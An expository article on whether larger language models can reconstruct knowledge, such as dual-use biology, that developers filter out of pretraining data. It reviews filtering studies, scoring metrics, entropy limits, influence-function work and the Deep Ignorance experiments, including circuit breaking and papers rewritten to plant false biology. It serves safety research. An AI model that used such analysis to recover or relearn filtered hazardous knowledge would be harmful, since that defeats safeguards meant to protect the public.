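# Whether larger language models reconstruct knowledge filtered out of their training data

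## What it means to reconstruct filtered knowledge

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by predicting it one small piece at a time. It learns to do this in pretraining, the long first stage of its development, when it processes an enormous collection of web pages, books and papers. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which announced an early model called GPT-2, reports that the model learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. It gained its other abilities, including some translation and question answering, as a by-product. Later and larger models have learned far more in the same way, including things their developers would rather leave out, such as knowledge useful for making biological weapons.

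Data filtering is the most direct way to keep knowledge out of a model. The developer removes selected documents, or selected words inside documents, before training begins. Companies already do this. OpenAI's technical document for a downloadable model, quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), mentions filtering the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge".

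A capable reader can often work out what a missing page said from the pages around it. If language models can do the same with filtered training data, a filter that works for today's models may fail for larger ones. Experiments can test this, but their results are hard to interpret unless we separate reconstruction from the other ways a filtered model can produce a removed answer.

### Size, loss and the forget domain

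Software first splits the training text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary (GPT-2 had 50,257 of them). The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that actually came next would have received a slightly higher probability. These numbers are called parameters, or weights, and a model's size is the number of parameters it has. Radford, Wu and colleagues compared four model sizes, from 117 million to about 1.5 billion parameters, in the 2019 GPT-2 paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. The amount of arithmetic needed for training, usually called compute, rises with both the size of the model and the length of the text.

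Loss is the standard measure of how well the predictions fit. For a text of N tokens it is

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | all earlier tokens),

the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that really occurred. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that gave it a tenth would have a loss of 2.30, so lower is better. Researchers can compute the loss on text from one subject only, and this is what makes it useful for judging a filter.

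The forget domain is the subject that the filter is meant to keep the model from learning. The name is slightly misleading, since a filtered model ideally never learned the material. The retain domain is everything on which performance should stay the same. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) chose medicine as a harmless forget domain because they lacked the resources to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. They measured loss on medical articles, biology articles and papers from unrelated fields. The biology articles were the most sensitive check, because biology is adjacent data, meaning text that the filter permits but that is close in subject to what it removes. The same division can be made for models that learn from protein sequences instead of sentences. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering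 in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) used viral proteins as the forget domain and all other proteins as the retain domain.

Developers commonly use a classifier, a smaller program that scores each document, to decide what to remove. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the score measures how harmful a document is and developers remove every document above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold removes more of the forget domain but also more harmless text. Rathi and Radford applied the same idea to single tokens, so they could remove a medical phrase and keep the rest of the page. In both cases the classifier recognises text about a subject, but the developer wants to prevent an ability. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that these don't always match, since some passages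 improve a model's skill in the forget domain without containing any forget-domain knowledge.

### Four routes to a removed answer

Suppose a developer wants a model with no knowledge of gallium, a soft metal, and sets a filter to remove every page that mentions it but leave the rest of chemistry in place. A user then asks the finished model for gallium's density, 5.9 grams per cubic centimetre, and the model gives that figure or one close to it.

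Perhaps a supplier's price list gave gallium's density next to the symbol Ga, and the classifier did not recognise it, so the model trained on it. Forget-domain material that the filter misses is called residue, and some of it is probably unavoidable. The best token classifier that Rathi and Radford built had an error rate of about 11% against their own reference labels. Some of those errors wrongly flag non-medical text, so only the rest let medical text through.

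Another possibility is that the filter worked perfectly and the model inferred gallium's density during training. The permitted pages give the densities of gallium's four neighbours in the periodic table: aluminium (2.7), indium (7.3), zinc (7.1) and germanium (5.3). Their average is 5.6. Training might fit the weights to the pattern in these numbers, so that the model immediately gives a figure near 5.6 when asked. Researchers call it out-of-context reasoning when a model draws a conclusion from facts spread over many training documents, none of which is in the prompt.

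A model can also make the same inference after training, in the intermediate steps that current models often write out before they answer. It could list gallium's four neighbours, average their densities and report the result, even if its weights held nothing about gallium. Dmitri Mendeleev did roughly this by hand in 1871, four years before anyone isolated the metal.

Finally, the user may have pasted a page about gallium into the prompt, or the model may have found one with a search tool. Filtering the training data doesn't affect such a page, and O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that filtered models use answers well when the prompt contains them. Researchers therefore separate closed-book tests, in which the model answers from its weights alone, from open-book tests, in which the prompt includes a text containing the answer.

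Only inference from permitted material, whether during training or at run time, counts as reconstruction. Residue, inference and reading need different remedies. A better classifier reduces residue but doesn't prevent inference. A developer can prevent inference only by removing adjacent data as well, and the more they remove, the worse the model performs in the retain domain. Preventing reading requires controlling what reaches the prompt. In-context learning is a borderline case because it combines reading with run-time inference. The model reads permitted reference material and uses it to solve a problem whose answer the material does not state.

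Larger models could in principle do better on each of these routes. Rathi and Radford warn that filtering might become more effective as models grow to a certain size and less effective beyond it, because a sufficiently capable model could learn a dangerous skill from the few samples that slip through the filter, or from a few examples that a search tool supplies in context. The worry is reasonable, but in both cases the model is shown examples of the skill, so the warning isn't evidence that models infer removed knowledge from related harmless material.

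Testing a model closed-book and requiring an immediate answer rules out reading and written reasoning as sources of the answer. It is much harder to tell whether the model learned the answer from residue, meaning text the filter missed, or inferred it during training. Both leave the answer in the weights, so distinguishing them requires searching the training data. One way to reduce this work is to use a date-limited model, which trains only on text written before a chosen year. Text written in 1900 can't contain a discovery made in 1930, so residue can enter only through documents that were misdated or edited later.

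### The French in GPT-2

The GPT-2 paper gives an early example of how easily text left in the training data after filtering can be mistaken for knowledge the model inferred. Radford and colleagues built their training set of about 8 million documents from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and deliberately removed non-English pages. They still tested the model on translation, using a prompt with a few pairs of English and French sentences followed by a new sentence to translate.

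GPT-2 could translate a little between English and French. BLEU, the usual measure of translation quality, scores how closely a machine's wording matches a human translation, on a scale up to 100. GPT-2 scored 5 from English into French, slightly worse than word-by-word substitution with an automatically built dictionary. It scored 11.5 from French into English, better than several systems designed to learn translation without paired texts, though the best of those scored 33.5. The handful of sentence pairs in the prompt could hardly have supplied the vocabulary, so GPT-2 appears to have learned some French even though its makers had filtered French out of its training data.

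Radford and colleagues were surprised and ran a language detector on the 40 gigabytes of training text. It found about 10 megabytes of French, which is one part in 4,000 and roughly 500 times less than earlier work on unsupervised translation had typically used. The French was also unusually useful for learning translation, since the researchers print examples in which an English page quotes a French sentence and then gives its meaning. Ten megabytes may be an undercount, because a detector can easily miss a phrase of three or four words inside an English paragraph.

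Seven years later, Rathi and Radford (Alec Radford is an author of both papers) describe the episode as a case of models gaining knowledge "seemingly not present in their training data". The knowledge was present, but in pieces too small to be caught by a filter that worked on whole pages. They use the case to argue for filtering tokens.

However, GPT-2 did more than repeat the residue in its training data. Radford and colleagues credit its better score when translating into English to its command of English, which it learned from permitted text. They also note that models beat trivial methods on tasks such as translation only once they are large enough. So a model with more capacity and better English got more out of the same 10 megabytes. A larger filtered model that scores higher on a removed subject may be inferring more from adjacent data or getting more out of the same residue, and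 the score alone is not enough to tell which.

### Three ways to score a filter

If there is no dispute about how a model acquired filtered knowledge, researchers can measure how much it acquired by training two models of the same size, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data, and giving both the same test. Nothing else should differ between the models. Chen and colleagues, for example, drew their filtered set from a larger pool so that both models saw the same number of documents.

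Write U for the unfiltered model's score, F for the filtered model's score and c for the score that blind guessing would earn, which is 25% on a test with four choices. People who say that a filter "works" may have any of these quantities in mind:

- the filtering gap, U − F
- the filtered model's own score above chance, F − c
- the share of the unfiltered model's above-chance score that the filtered model reaches, (F − c) / (U − c)

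They can point in opposite directions. In the following table every number is invented.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered score | 40% | 70% |
| Filtered score | 27% | 40% |
| Filtering gap | 13 points | 30 points |
| Filtered score above chance | 2 points | 15 points |
| Share reached | 2/15, or 13% | 15/45, or 33% |

The accuracy gap between the unfiltered and filtered models is more than twice as wide at the large size as at the small one, which suggests that the filter works better on the large model. But the large filtered model also answers many more questions correctly than the small filtered one. Its above-chance accuracy is a third of its unfiltered counterpart's, compared with less than a seventh for the small model, so by this ratio the filter works less well on the large model.

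The share can rise even as the gap widens. It equals 1 − (U − F) / (U − c), so it rises whenever the gap, U − F, grows by a smaller factor than the unfiltered model's score above chance, U − c. In the table, the gap grows by a factor of 2.3 and the score above chance by a factor of 3. A widening gap alone is therefore weak evidence about leakage. Maiwald and colleagues found, for instance, that the gap in their protein models widened because the unfiltered models improved faster with size, though the filtered ones also improved.

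Published results need the same care, because correct descriptions of the same result can give different impressions. Chen and colleagues report that filtering lowered a model's accuracy on a four-choice test of hazardous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. The drop is only 2.9 points, but they describe it as a 33% reduction because the unfiltered model scored just 8.7 points above chance and lost a third of that margin. The filtered model kept about two thirds of it.

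Which measure matters most depends on the purpose. The gap is the natural evidence that the filter had an effect. For someone worried about misuse, the filtered model's own score matters more, since a person who has only that model can't use what the unfiltered one knows. The share comes closest to measuring whether filtering becomes less effective as models grow, but it is unstable when the unfiltered model is weak. One extra point for the small filtered model in the table would raise its share from 13% to 20%.

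The share also depends on c, and 25% may be too low. Test questions often give away their answers through wording or length. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option scores 46% on a widely used four-choice biology test, which is more than the large filtered model scores in the invented table. If larger models are better at exploiting such hints, their true floor is higher. With a floor of 35% for the large model and 25% for the small one, the large model's share falls from 15/45 to 5/35, or about 14%, close to the small model's 13%. On those figures, 10 of the 15 points that looked like leaked knowledge came from test-taking skill. A cloze test guards against this by measuring the probability the model assigns to each answer without showing it the list of choices.

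Loss has no suitable guessing level to use as a baseline, because even a model that never saw a medical text will predict much of a medical article from grammar and ordinary vocabulary. Without an obvious point at which medical knowledge is zero, researchers can't calculate what share of that knowledge a filtered model has. They instead report the gap in loss between filtered and unfiltered models, or the compute slowdown, which is how many times more training compute a filtered model needs to match an unfiltered model's loss in the forget domain. A slowdown of 100 means that the filtered model does no better in that domain than an unfiltered one trained with a hundredth of the compute. The slowdown can grow with model size even while the filtered model's loss keeps falling.

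## What permitted text can and cannot imply

The worry that filtering becomes leakier as models grow rests on an argument with three premises:

1. The permitted text implies the removed knowledge.
2. Larger models draw more of the implications of their training text.
3. The filter leaves the implying text in place.

If all three hold, a larger filtered model should score higher in the forget domain even if the filter missed nothing. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models will not necessarily narrow, since unfiltered models also improve with size.

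*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) provides the usual argument that permitted text implies what was removed. A developer could delete every statement of a hazardous fact and still leave implicit evidence for it, for instance in descriptions of standard laboratory procedures. Permitted text may imply some removed facts, but it does not imply a fact that no permitted page bears on, or one whose clues make sense only to someone who has read the removed pages.

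The claim about larger models would be false if extra parameters mostly served to memorise more of the text. There is some reason to suspect this, because training adjusts a model only to predict the text it is given. If no permitted page mentions gallium, no training step corrects the model's estimate of gallium's density, and the estimate will be good only if a pattern learned from other pages also holds for gallium. A larger model may well learn more of these patterns. Treutlein and colleagues found that GPT-4 inferred facts from scattered training documents better than GPT-3.5 did, though not reliably. But nothing in training favours the patterns that matter in the forget domain.

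A developer can deliberately make the remaining premise false by also removing the adjacent data. The model loses little of use if the text that implies the filtered knowledge is a handful of specialist pages, but a great deal if it is the periodic table.

### Deduction, analogy and record

Whether permitted text implies a removed fact depends heavily on the kind of fact. Some can be deduced. Suppose a filter removes every page that states how long sunlight takes to reach Neptune. The permitted pages still give Neptune's distance from the Sun, about 4.5 billion kilometres, and the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. A model that has both numbers and can divide can calculate the travel time from them alone, which is about 15,000 seconds, or a little over four hours.

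Analogy can make other facts probable but not certain. Averaging gallium's four neighbours in the periodic table gave nearly the right density, but the same method fails badly for its melting point. The neighbours' melting points average 544 °C (aluminium 660 °C, indium 157 °C, zinc 420 °C and germanium 938 °C), but gallium melts at about 30 °C. A larger model might learn that melting points vary more erratically across the periodic table than densities do, and give the average less weight. Its confidence would then be better calibrated, but it still wouldn't have the correct melting point.

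Finally, some records of observation are arbitrary. Suppose a museum gives its exhibits three-digit inventory numbers in no particular order, and a filter removes the page that lists the number of a certain vase. No amount of knowledge about vases or museums will recover the number, because it can be learned only by observation.

Practical knowledge usually combines facts that can be inferred from other knowledge with facts that have to be found by trial. In a dairy's method for making goat's cheese, for example, general chemistry implies that acid will curdle the milk, and experience with cow's milk makes it likely that goat's milk will set in a similar way. But the dairy learned by trial that this cheese tastes best after eleven weeks in its cellar. If a filter removes the recipe from the training data, a model is far more likely to reconstruct the curdling step than the aging time.

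### The entropy floor

In information theory, entropy is the remaining uncertainty about a fact, measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. If the vase's number is equally likely to be any of 1,000, the entropy is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. Suppose a visitor's blog post, which the filter permits, mentions that the number begins with 34. That leaves ten candidates, 340 to 349, and an entropy of log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. The permitted text has supplied log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, but not the remaining 3.3.

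Write Y for the answer, S for the permitted text and q for the probability that a model gives to the right answer. Then for any model that learned only from S,

average of −log₂ q ≥ H(Y) − I(Y; S),

where H(Y) is the entropy before anyone reads S, and I(Y; S), the mutual information, is the number of bits that S carries about Y. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, use the same relation for a model's internal representation of its input: if that representation carries no information about the answer, no method of reading it can beat guessing from the overall frequency of each answer. The step from text to weights is short. Training computes the weights from S and some random numbers that have nothing to do with the vase, so the weights can't carry more information about Y than S does.

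Model size doesn't appear in the formula. A small model might fail to connect the blog post with the question and remain 10 bits short. A larger one might get down to 3.3 bits, but one a thousand times larger could get no lower. In nats, the unit of training loss, this floor is ln 10, or 2.30. Averaged over many such vases, the best possible closed-book model names the right number one time in ten. Longer written reasoning can't improve on that because it adds no information about the vase, but a search tool can.

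For facts that can be deduced from the permitted text, the floor is zero. Only the filtered model's ability then limits whether it can reach the answer, so the argument that leakage grows with scale is strongest for these facts.

The floor also depends on the training text, and developers usually train larger models on more text. If the larger collection includes a second blog post that mentions that the vase's number is odd, five candidates remain and the floor drops to 2.3 bits. A larger training run can therefore end up below the floor of a smaller one, but not below its own.

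A low floor may offer little protection. Someone who can check each candidate needs at most ten attempts, but might have needed 1,000 without the blog post. Multiple-choice tests can also hide the floor. Suppose a test lists the vase's number beside three wrong ones, picked at random from the other 999. A model that has learned that the number begins with 34 can nearly always rule out all three, and will answer about 99% of such questions correctly. Without the list, it would be right 10% of the time. A cloze test has the same problem if the scorer compares only those four answers.

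### Independence from the removed documents

A model may still be able to do what the removed documents teach, even if its finished weights carry no information about those documents. Rosati and colleagues explain why by treating the permitted documents and the harmful documents as two random samples, drawn independently of each other. A perfect filter removes the whole harmful sample, so the weights depend only on the permitted one, and the mutual information between the weights and the harmful sample is exactly zero. But this doesn't measure everything the model knows about the task, because safe data "can support that task" while remaining independent of the harmful sample.

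In a harmless example from arithmetic, a teacher picks pairs of numbers at random and writes out 1,000 multiplication problems with their answers, and a filter removes the whole worksheet. A model trained on other arithmetic may still solve every problem, even though its weights give no clue to which ones the teacher chose. If the filter had instead removed a page of random inventory numbers, a model whose weights were independent of that page could only guess the numbers. The worksheet is recoverable because its problems follow a rule that the model can learn from other examples in the permitted text.

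The assumption of independent samples makes filtering easier than it is on the real web, where permitted pages cite, summarise and dispute the pages that a filter removes. The guarantee fails even under this assumption, so developers can't rely on it for real web data. The result doesn't show how often a removed ability survives, or whether it survives more often in larger models.

### Whether models are confined to their training distribution

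Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026) claim in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N* that language models can only interpolate within their training data, and that making the models larger cannot change this. If they are right, the worry that larger models will reconstruct filtered knowledge mostly disappears. By their definition, a model can't reliably do a task if the required output lies outside the convex hull of the training data, if the task needs causal reasoning that the learned correlations don't encode, or if it depends on information from after the training data ends.

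The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages. This describes reasoning by averaging quite well. Gallium's density lies between those of its four neighbours, so some weighted average gives the right value, but its melting point is lower than all of theirs, so no weighted average can. The hull doesn't describe the use of a rule. Neptune is the farthest planet, so the time sunlight takes to reach it lies outside the range for the other planets, yet a single division gives the answer. One could argue that this division is inside the hull because it resembles thousands of divisions in the training data, but then the condition depends entirely on the space in which one draws the hull. Kimuya and colleagues don't specify that space, and they assert that their test task lies outside the hull without measuring it.

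The condition about causal reasoning has a similar weakness. The paper defines the learned correlations as whatever conditional probabilities the weights encode, which nobody can establish without testing what the model can do. A failure then counts as proof that the task was beyond the horizon. Some later information can also be worked out in advance, as when astronomers compute the dates of eclipses decades ahead. The paper adds that extrapolation breaks down when the future departs from past patterns, but this is a much weaker claim than the condition needs.

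Their experiment used a short circuit in which diodes limit the voltage. They asked one GPT-5.2-class model to generate voltage and current readings for this circuit, once from the basic electrical values and once with a full description of the procedure. They then compared the output with real measurements. The model did badly. Its readings obeyed Ohm's law almost perfectly, with discrepancies of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms. The real readings had discrepancies of about 6 × 10⁻³ ohms, because sensors add separate noise to each reading. When the prompt included the full procedure, the model put every voltage below 0.3 volts, but all the real voltages were above that.

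These failures are real, but they are weak evidence for a fixed limit. Adding independent noise to two columns of numbers takes a line or two of code, so the architecture can hardly prevent it. The model also failed below 0.3 volts, on the easy side of the supposed boundary. The authors expected it to succeed there by using the familiar form of Ohm's law, but its current fell as the voltage rose. Because the model failed on both sides, the experiment can't show where the boundary is. It also tested only one model, so it can't show that size makes no difference.

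Kimuya and colleagues say in their conclusion that they aren't claiming the absolute version of their thesis, which a single confirmed new result from a model would refute. Their thesis deserves little weight as an objection to reconstruction, because the entropy floor already explains why models can't recover arbitrary records and does so without ruling out deduction.

### What larger models draw on

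Researchers can also estimate which training documents a model relied on for a given answer. The early large study is by Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. An influence function predicts how a model's output would change if its training data contained one more copy of a document. Retraining the model for every document would cost far too much, so the method approximates the effect from the finished weights θ:

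influence of document z = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

Here ∇L(z, θ) is the direction in the weights that raises the loss on z fastest, and the minus sign is there because training moves the weights the opposite way. The matrix H describes how sharply the loss on the whole training set curves, and multiplying by its inverse shrinks changes to the weights that would steeply raise that loss. The term ∇f(θ) then converts the change in weights into a change in the log-probability of the answer under study.

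Grosse and colleagues compared models from 810 million to 52 billion parameters. One question they used was a school arithmetic problem about a girl who sells clips to her friends. For the smallest model, the influential text they print comes from a lawsuit over the clips that hold up an elevator. For the largest, they print a passage that calculates the average number of friends in a group. They also took the English passages that most influenced the answer to an English question and measured how much those passages influenced the answers to its Korean and Turkish translations. The influence was close to nil in the smallest model and increased with model size.

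This is early evidence that larger models are helped by text related more abstractly to the answer, as the argument about scale requires, but there are two important exceptions. First, for simple facts, such as which index people use to measure inflation, the most influential passages often stated the answer, whatever the model's size. Second, a passage had almost no influence if it gave the two halves of a relation in the opposite order from the question. Reversing a statement is one of the easiest inferences, so this finding counts against the idea that training works out everything the text implies.

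Influence functions are also an imperfect guide to filtering because they estimate the effect of one document, while a filter removes a whole subject. If 500 pages state a fact, removing one changes little, but removing all 500 may change a lot.

Later work separated facts from reasoning more carefully. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on two models, of 7 and 35 billion parameters. For each model they used 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, and looked for the answer in the 500 most influential documents:

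| | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematical questions with the answer in the top 500 | 7.4% | 0% |

Ruis and colleagues expect that the fall from 55% to 30% reflects the larger model's more obscure questions, such as the year in which Yale's Beinecke Library opened, rather than less dependence on pages that state the answer. The contrast between facts and mathematics is more informative. For 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, a search of a sample of the documents found answers to steps of the calculation, but these had not ranked among the most influential. The documents that ranked highly often showed a method. For questions about the slope of a line, documents that show how to calculate it, in code or in formulas, appeared in the top 100 for 16 of 20 questions in the smaller model and for all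 20 in the larger.

A filter that deletes pages with worked answers would therefore leave most of the support for this kind of ability in place. The evidence covers only elementary mathematics, and the documents studied were a sample of the training data. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that rarer and more influential pages could lie outside that sample, though they think this unlikely.

For facts, filtering may even work better on larger models. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained models of 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on the same web text. They then traced the models' answers to factual questions, such as which country Carleton College is in, back to training documents. As models grew and trained on more text, the most influential documents were increasingly those that state the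 fact. This suggests that larger models depend more on the pages a filter would remove.

However, the match was far from complete even in the 8-billion-parameter model, where an ordinary keyword search found pages that state a fact better than a search for the most influential pages did. Chang and colleagues found that many influential passages don't contain the fact and only strengthen the model's priors about common names or typical answers. For instance, a page about other American colleges could make "USA" a more likely answer for Carleton without mentioning Carleton. A filter that removed every page about Carleton would leave that page in place, and the model might still answer correctly by analogy.

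## Biology filtering in a 6.9-billion-parameter model

Comparing a filtered model with an otherwise identical unfiltered one gives more direct evidence about filtering than tracing a model's answers back to its training documents. O'Brien and colleagues made this comparison in August 2025 for dual-use biology, meaning knowledge that serves medicine and public health but could also help someone make a weapon. Most of them work at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that releases its models openly, or at the UK AI Security Institute.

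### Two filters and an unfiltered twin

All of O'Brien and colleagues' models have 6.9 billion parameters and copy the architecture of Pythia, an earlier family of research models. Each trained on 550 billion tokens, the first 500 billion of which came from about 410 million English web documents. The last 50 billion were for a final stage called annealing, which used half web text and half more selective material, such as scientific papers, Wikipedia articles and instructions with model answers. The researchers included more science than usual in this stage so that the unfiltered model would learn enough biology for filtering to make a difference. They trained only until that model answered about half the questions on a standard biology test correctly, and used the rest of their budget to train filtered versions.

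The filter starts with a list of keywords. A language model extracted specialist terms from 15,231 papers that experts had placed in the forget domain, and the researchers kept 6,178 terms that were not too common in general biology papers. The filter flags any document that contains at least two of these terms. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, can then check the flagged documents and clear the harmless ones. Filtering added less than 1% to the compute needed for training.

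The "strong" filter skips the classifier and removes every document the keyword list flags, which came to 8.42% of the web documents in the main stage and 9.36% of the documents in the annealing stage. The "weak" filter works the same way in the main stage but uses the classifier during annealing, where it removed 4.96%. The filtered models were trained twice on a little of the remaining text to reach 550 billion tokens. Everything else was the same as for the unfiltered model, so any difference in scores comes from the removed text or from chance variation between training runs.

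The keyword list includes terms as general as "bioinformatics" and "vertebrate cells". In tests on labelled documents, about half of those it flagged were outside the forget domain. Even with the classifier, the filter removed an article about a basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19. The filter therefore also removed much of the adjacent data from which a model might have reconstructed the missing knowledge.

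### A test that rewards guessing

The biology test is part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. It has 1,273 four-choice questions on background knowledge that is fairly harmless in itself but related to biological weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so a filtered model could do well on the test while knowing very little.

To measure the problem, O'Brien and colleagues showed three larger models the answer choices without the questions. The models picked the right answer 50% to 55% of the time, and all three were right on the same 405 questions. Removing those left a "robust" set of 868 questions. The researchers also built a cloze set of 1,076 questions, leaving out those that make sense only alongside their answer choices, such as ones with the answer "all of the above". A model's choice on a cloze question is the answer to which it assigns the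 highest probability, after a correction for length.

Guessing can still raise a score on the robust set, because the set keeps every question that only one or two of the three models guessed correctly. Llama 3.3 70B, the best guesser, chose correctly on 696 of the 1,273 questions. Subtracting the 405 removed questions leaves 291 correct out of 868, or 33.5%. The same calculation gives 28.7% and 26.8% for the other two models. Therefore, 25% is too low a baseline for a model that is good at exams.

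### Results on the two tests

The table gives closed-book scores for the three main models. The first two rows cover the forget domain, where filtering should lower scores, and the other rows cover general skills.

| | Unfiltered | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust multiple choice | 43.0% | 34.0% | 35.4% |
| Cloze | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 44.9% | 44.8% | 43.2% |
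| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 76.4% | 76.9% | 75.7% |
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 47.1% | 54.1% | 47.3% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 55.8% | 55.8% | 55.9% |

Filtering barely changed general skills, and the largest loss was 1.7 points on MMLU under the strong filter. The weakly filtered model's gain on LAMBADA is probably mostly noise, since the unfiltered model scored 51.9% on that test in another evaluation in the same paper. O'Brien and colleagues claim no net harm only for skills outside biology. They were surprised that removing so much text did so little harm, and concluded that developers should worry more about filtering too little than too much.

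On the cloze test, both filtered models do about as well as chance. With 1,076 questions, blind guessing would typically land within 1.3 points of 25%, so neither 24.4% nor 26.8% is good evidence of any knowledge. But on multiple choice, the filtered models score 9 and 10 points above 25%, which is far too much for luck. The weakly filtered model's margin above chance is 50% of the unfiltered model's on multiple choice and 16% on the cloze test. For the strongly filtered model, the shares are 58% and zero. Whether the filter removed nearly all of the knowledge or only about half depends on where the extra multiple-choice points came from.

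### Where the extra points came from

Test-taking skill could account for most of them. If the baseline is 33.5%, the score of the best model that saw only the choices, the share falls from 50% to 5% for the weak filter and from 58% to 20% for the strong one. These figures are close to the cloze results. The baseline may be too high, because the model that set it, Llama 3.3 70B, is much stronger and probably a better guesser. But O'Brien and colleagues also found that manipulating the filtered models' internal activity raised their multiple-choice scores but not their cloze scores. They suspect that this improved the models' exam technique without adding any knowledge of biology.

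The researchers also checked whether the filtered models did worse than the unfiltered one only because the filter had removed exam-style text. They trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on nearly 99,000 more multiple-choice documents, which they had first screened with the keyword list. Both models gained about 2 points on the robust set, and the gap between them stayed just under 10 points, so lack of practice with exam-style text doesn't explain it.

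However, guessing and knowledge are hard to separate. On the 405 questions that the three larger models could guess, the unfiltered model scored 73.3%, the weakly filtered one 56.8% and the strongly filtered one 49.1%. Filtering biology papers should have made little difference if wording and length alone gave away the answers. It probably lowered the scores because a reader who knows some biology can often see that one choice is true and the other three are nonsense, even without the question. The filtered models may be doing the same with the general biology they still have. This would be a weak form of reconstruction, since the model uses permitted knowledge to find a removed answer, but it works only when the answer is already among the choices.

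The remaining points above random may also come from documents the filter missed. The keyword list caught 98% of the forget-domain documents in a labelled test set, but that set was mostly scientific papers and rewritten versions of them, which are easier to recognise than forum posts or lecture transcripts. O'Brien and colleagues didn't measure how much the filter missed in the real training data. They argue that it must have caught enough because the scores fell to nearly random. That is reasonable evidence that the filter works, but it can't help explain the points that remain.

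Even a small miss rate could leave a lot of forget-domain text in the training data. If 1% of the 410 million web documents belonged to the forget domain and the keyword list missed 2% of those, the model would have trained on about 82,000 forget-domain documents. In the 2026 conference version of the paper, O'Brien and colleagues tested a similar number by training the weakly filtered model on the 80,000 removed documents that the classifier had rated most likely to be hazardous. They report that the protection from filtering held up, and that the model learned less from these documents than from the same amount of text from expert-selected papers. Missed documents scattered through the main training run could have a different effect, but they would have to be numerous or unusually informative to explain 9 points.

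Both residue and full reconstruction also have trouble explaining the cloze results. A model with half the unfiltered model's knowledge should score about 31% on the cloze test, well above either filtered model's score. This argument would be decisive if the cloze test were as sensitive as the robust set, but it seems to be less so. Gemma-3 4B, a small model from Google, scored 52.4% on the robust set, about 9 points more than the unfiltered model, but the two scored almost the same on the cloze test. Either Gemma is better at exams or the cloze test misses some real knowledge. If the test does miss some, a filtered model could know a little of the removed subject and still score at chance.

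The researchers also ran a comparison that bears more directly on reconstruction, although its purpose was to find the best filter. They trained another model on data filtered with the classifier in both stages, which kept many adjacent documents that the keyword list alone would have removed. If a 6.9-billion-parameter model could infer much of the forget domain from neighbouring biology, this model should have beaten the strongly filtered one. It scored 35.3% on multiple choice and 25.7% on the cloze test, compared with 35.4% and 24.4% for the strongly filtered model. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. The looser filter may also have let in more residue, so the comparison suggests that at this size neither the extra adjacent data nor any extra residue helped much.

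Exam technique, helped by general knowledge of biology, therefore probably explains the points above chance. However, the experiment is a weak test of reconstruction because the models performed poorly for their size. In one comparison on the robust set, the unfiltered twin scored 43.2%, while OLMo-2 7B, another open research model trained without filtering, scored 58.3% and Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.6%. A model that learned so few of the facts stated in its training text is unlikely to be good at inferring unstated ones.

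O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works here because the knowledge is precise and comes from a small part of the training data. They don't expect it to work as well for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply with harmful requests, which a model can learn without knowing any particular fact. They tested 1.7-billion-parameter models that another group had trained and found that removing toxic and harmful text from the training data had given little lasting protection against harmful behaviour. This agrees with the entropy argument that a filter protects best when the remaining text contains little information about what it removed.

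### False biology and unrelated text

O'Brien and colleagues expected that teaching a filtered model false biology would protect it further. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the 24,453 papers in WMDP's forget collection in two ways. One version changed names, numbers and technical terms so that a non-expert wouldn't notice. The other kept each paragraph's subject but filled the paragraph with misplaced school-level cell biology. They then mixed the false papers into the data for the annealing stage.

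The false papers slightly slowed the models' relearning of the removed subject on the multiple-choice test, but overall they often raised the filtered models' scores on tests of that subject, the opposite of what O'Brien and colleagues had hoped. The researchers suggest that the false papers made the models more familiar with biological language and so better at exploiting hints in the tests. They also think the papers failed to give the models any coherent false beliefs because Claude altered each one separately.

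Some true material probably survived as well. In the subtler version, Claude was supposed to leave common knowledge alone, and it may have missed some of the advanced facts it was meant to change. So the experiment doesn't prove that false text alone raises scores. Still, it is a reason for caution when a filtered model's score creeps upward, because the model may have become more fluent in the subject's vocabulary without recovering the facts.

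Training on text unrelated to biology had no such effect. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on Wikipedia articles for thousands more steps, and the models' forget-domain scores didn't change. The same articles quickly restored the scores of models that had learned the biology and then undergone circuit breaking, a treatment that scrambles a model's internal activity when a forbidden subject comes up. The contrast suggests that circuit breaking had only hidden the knowledge, while the filtered models had never learned it. It is weaker evidence about whether models can infer the missing knowledge, since a general collection of Wikipedia articles contains few of the clues from which a model might work out dual-use biology.

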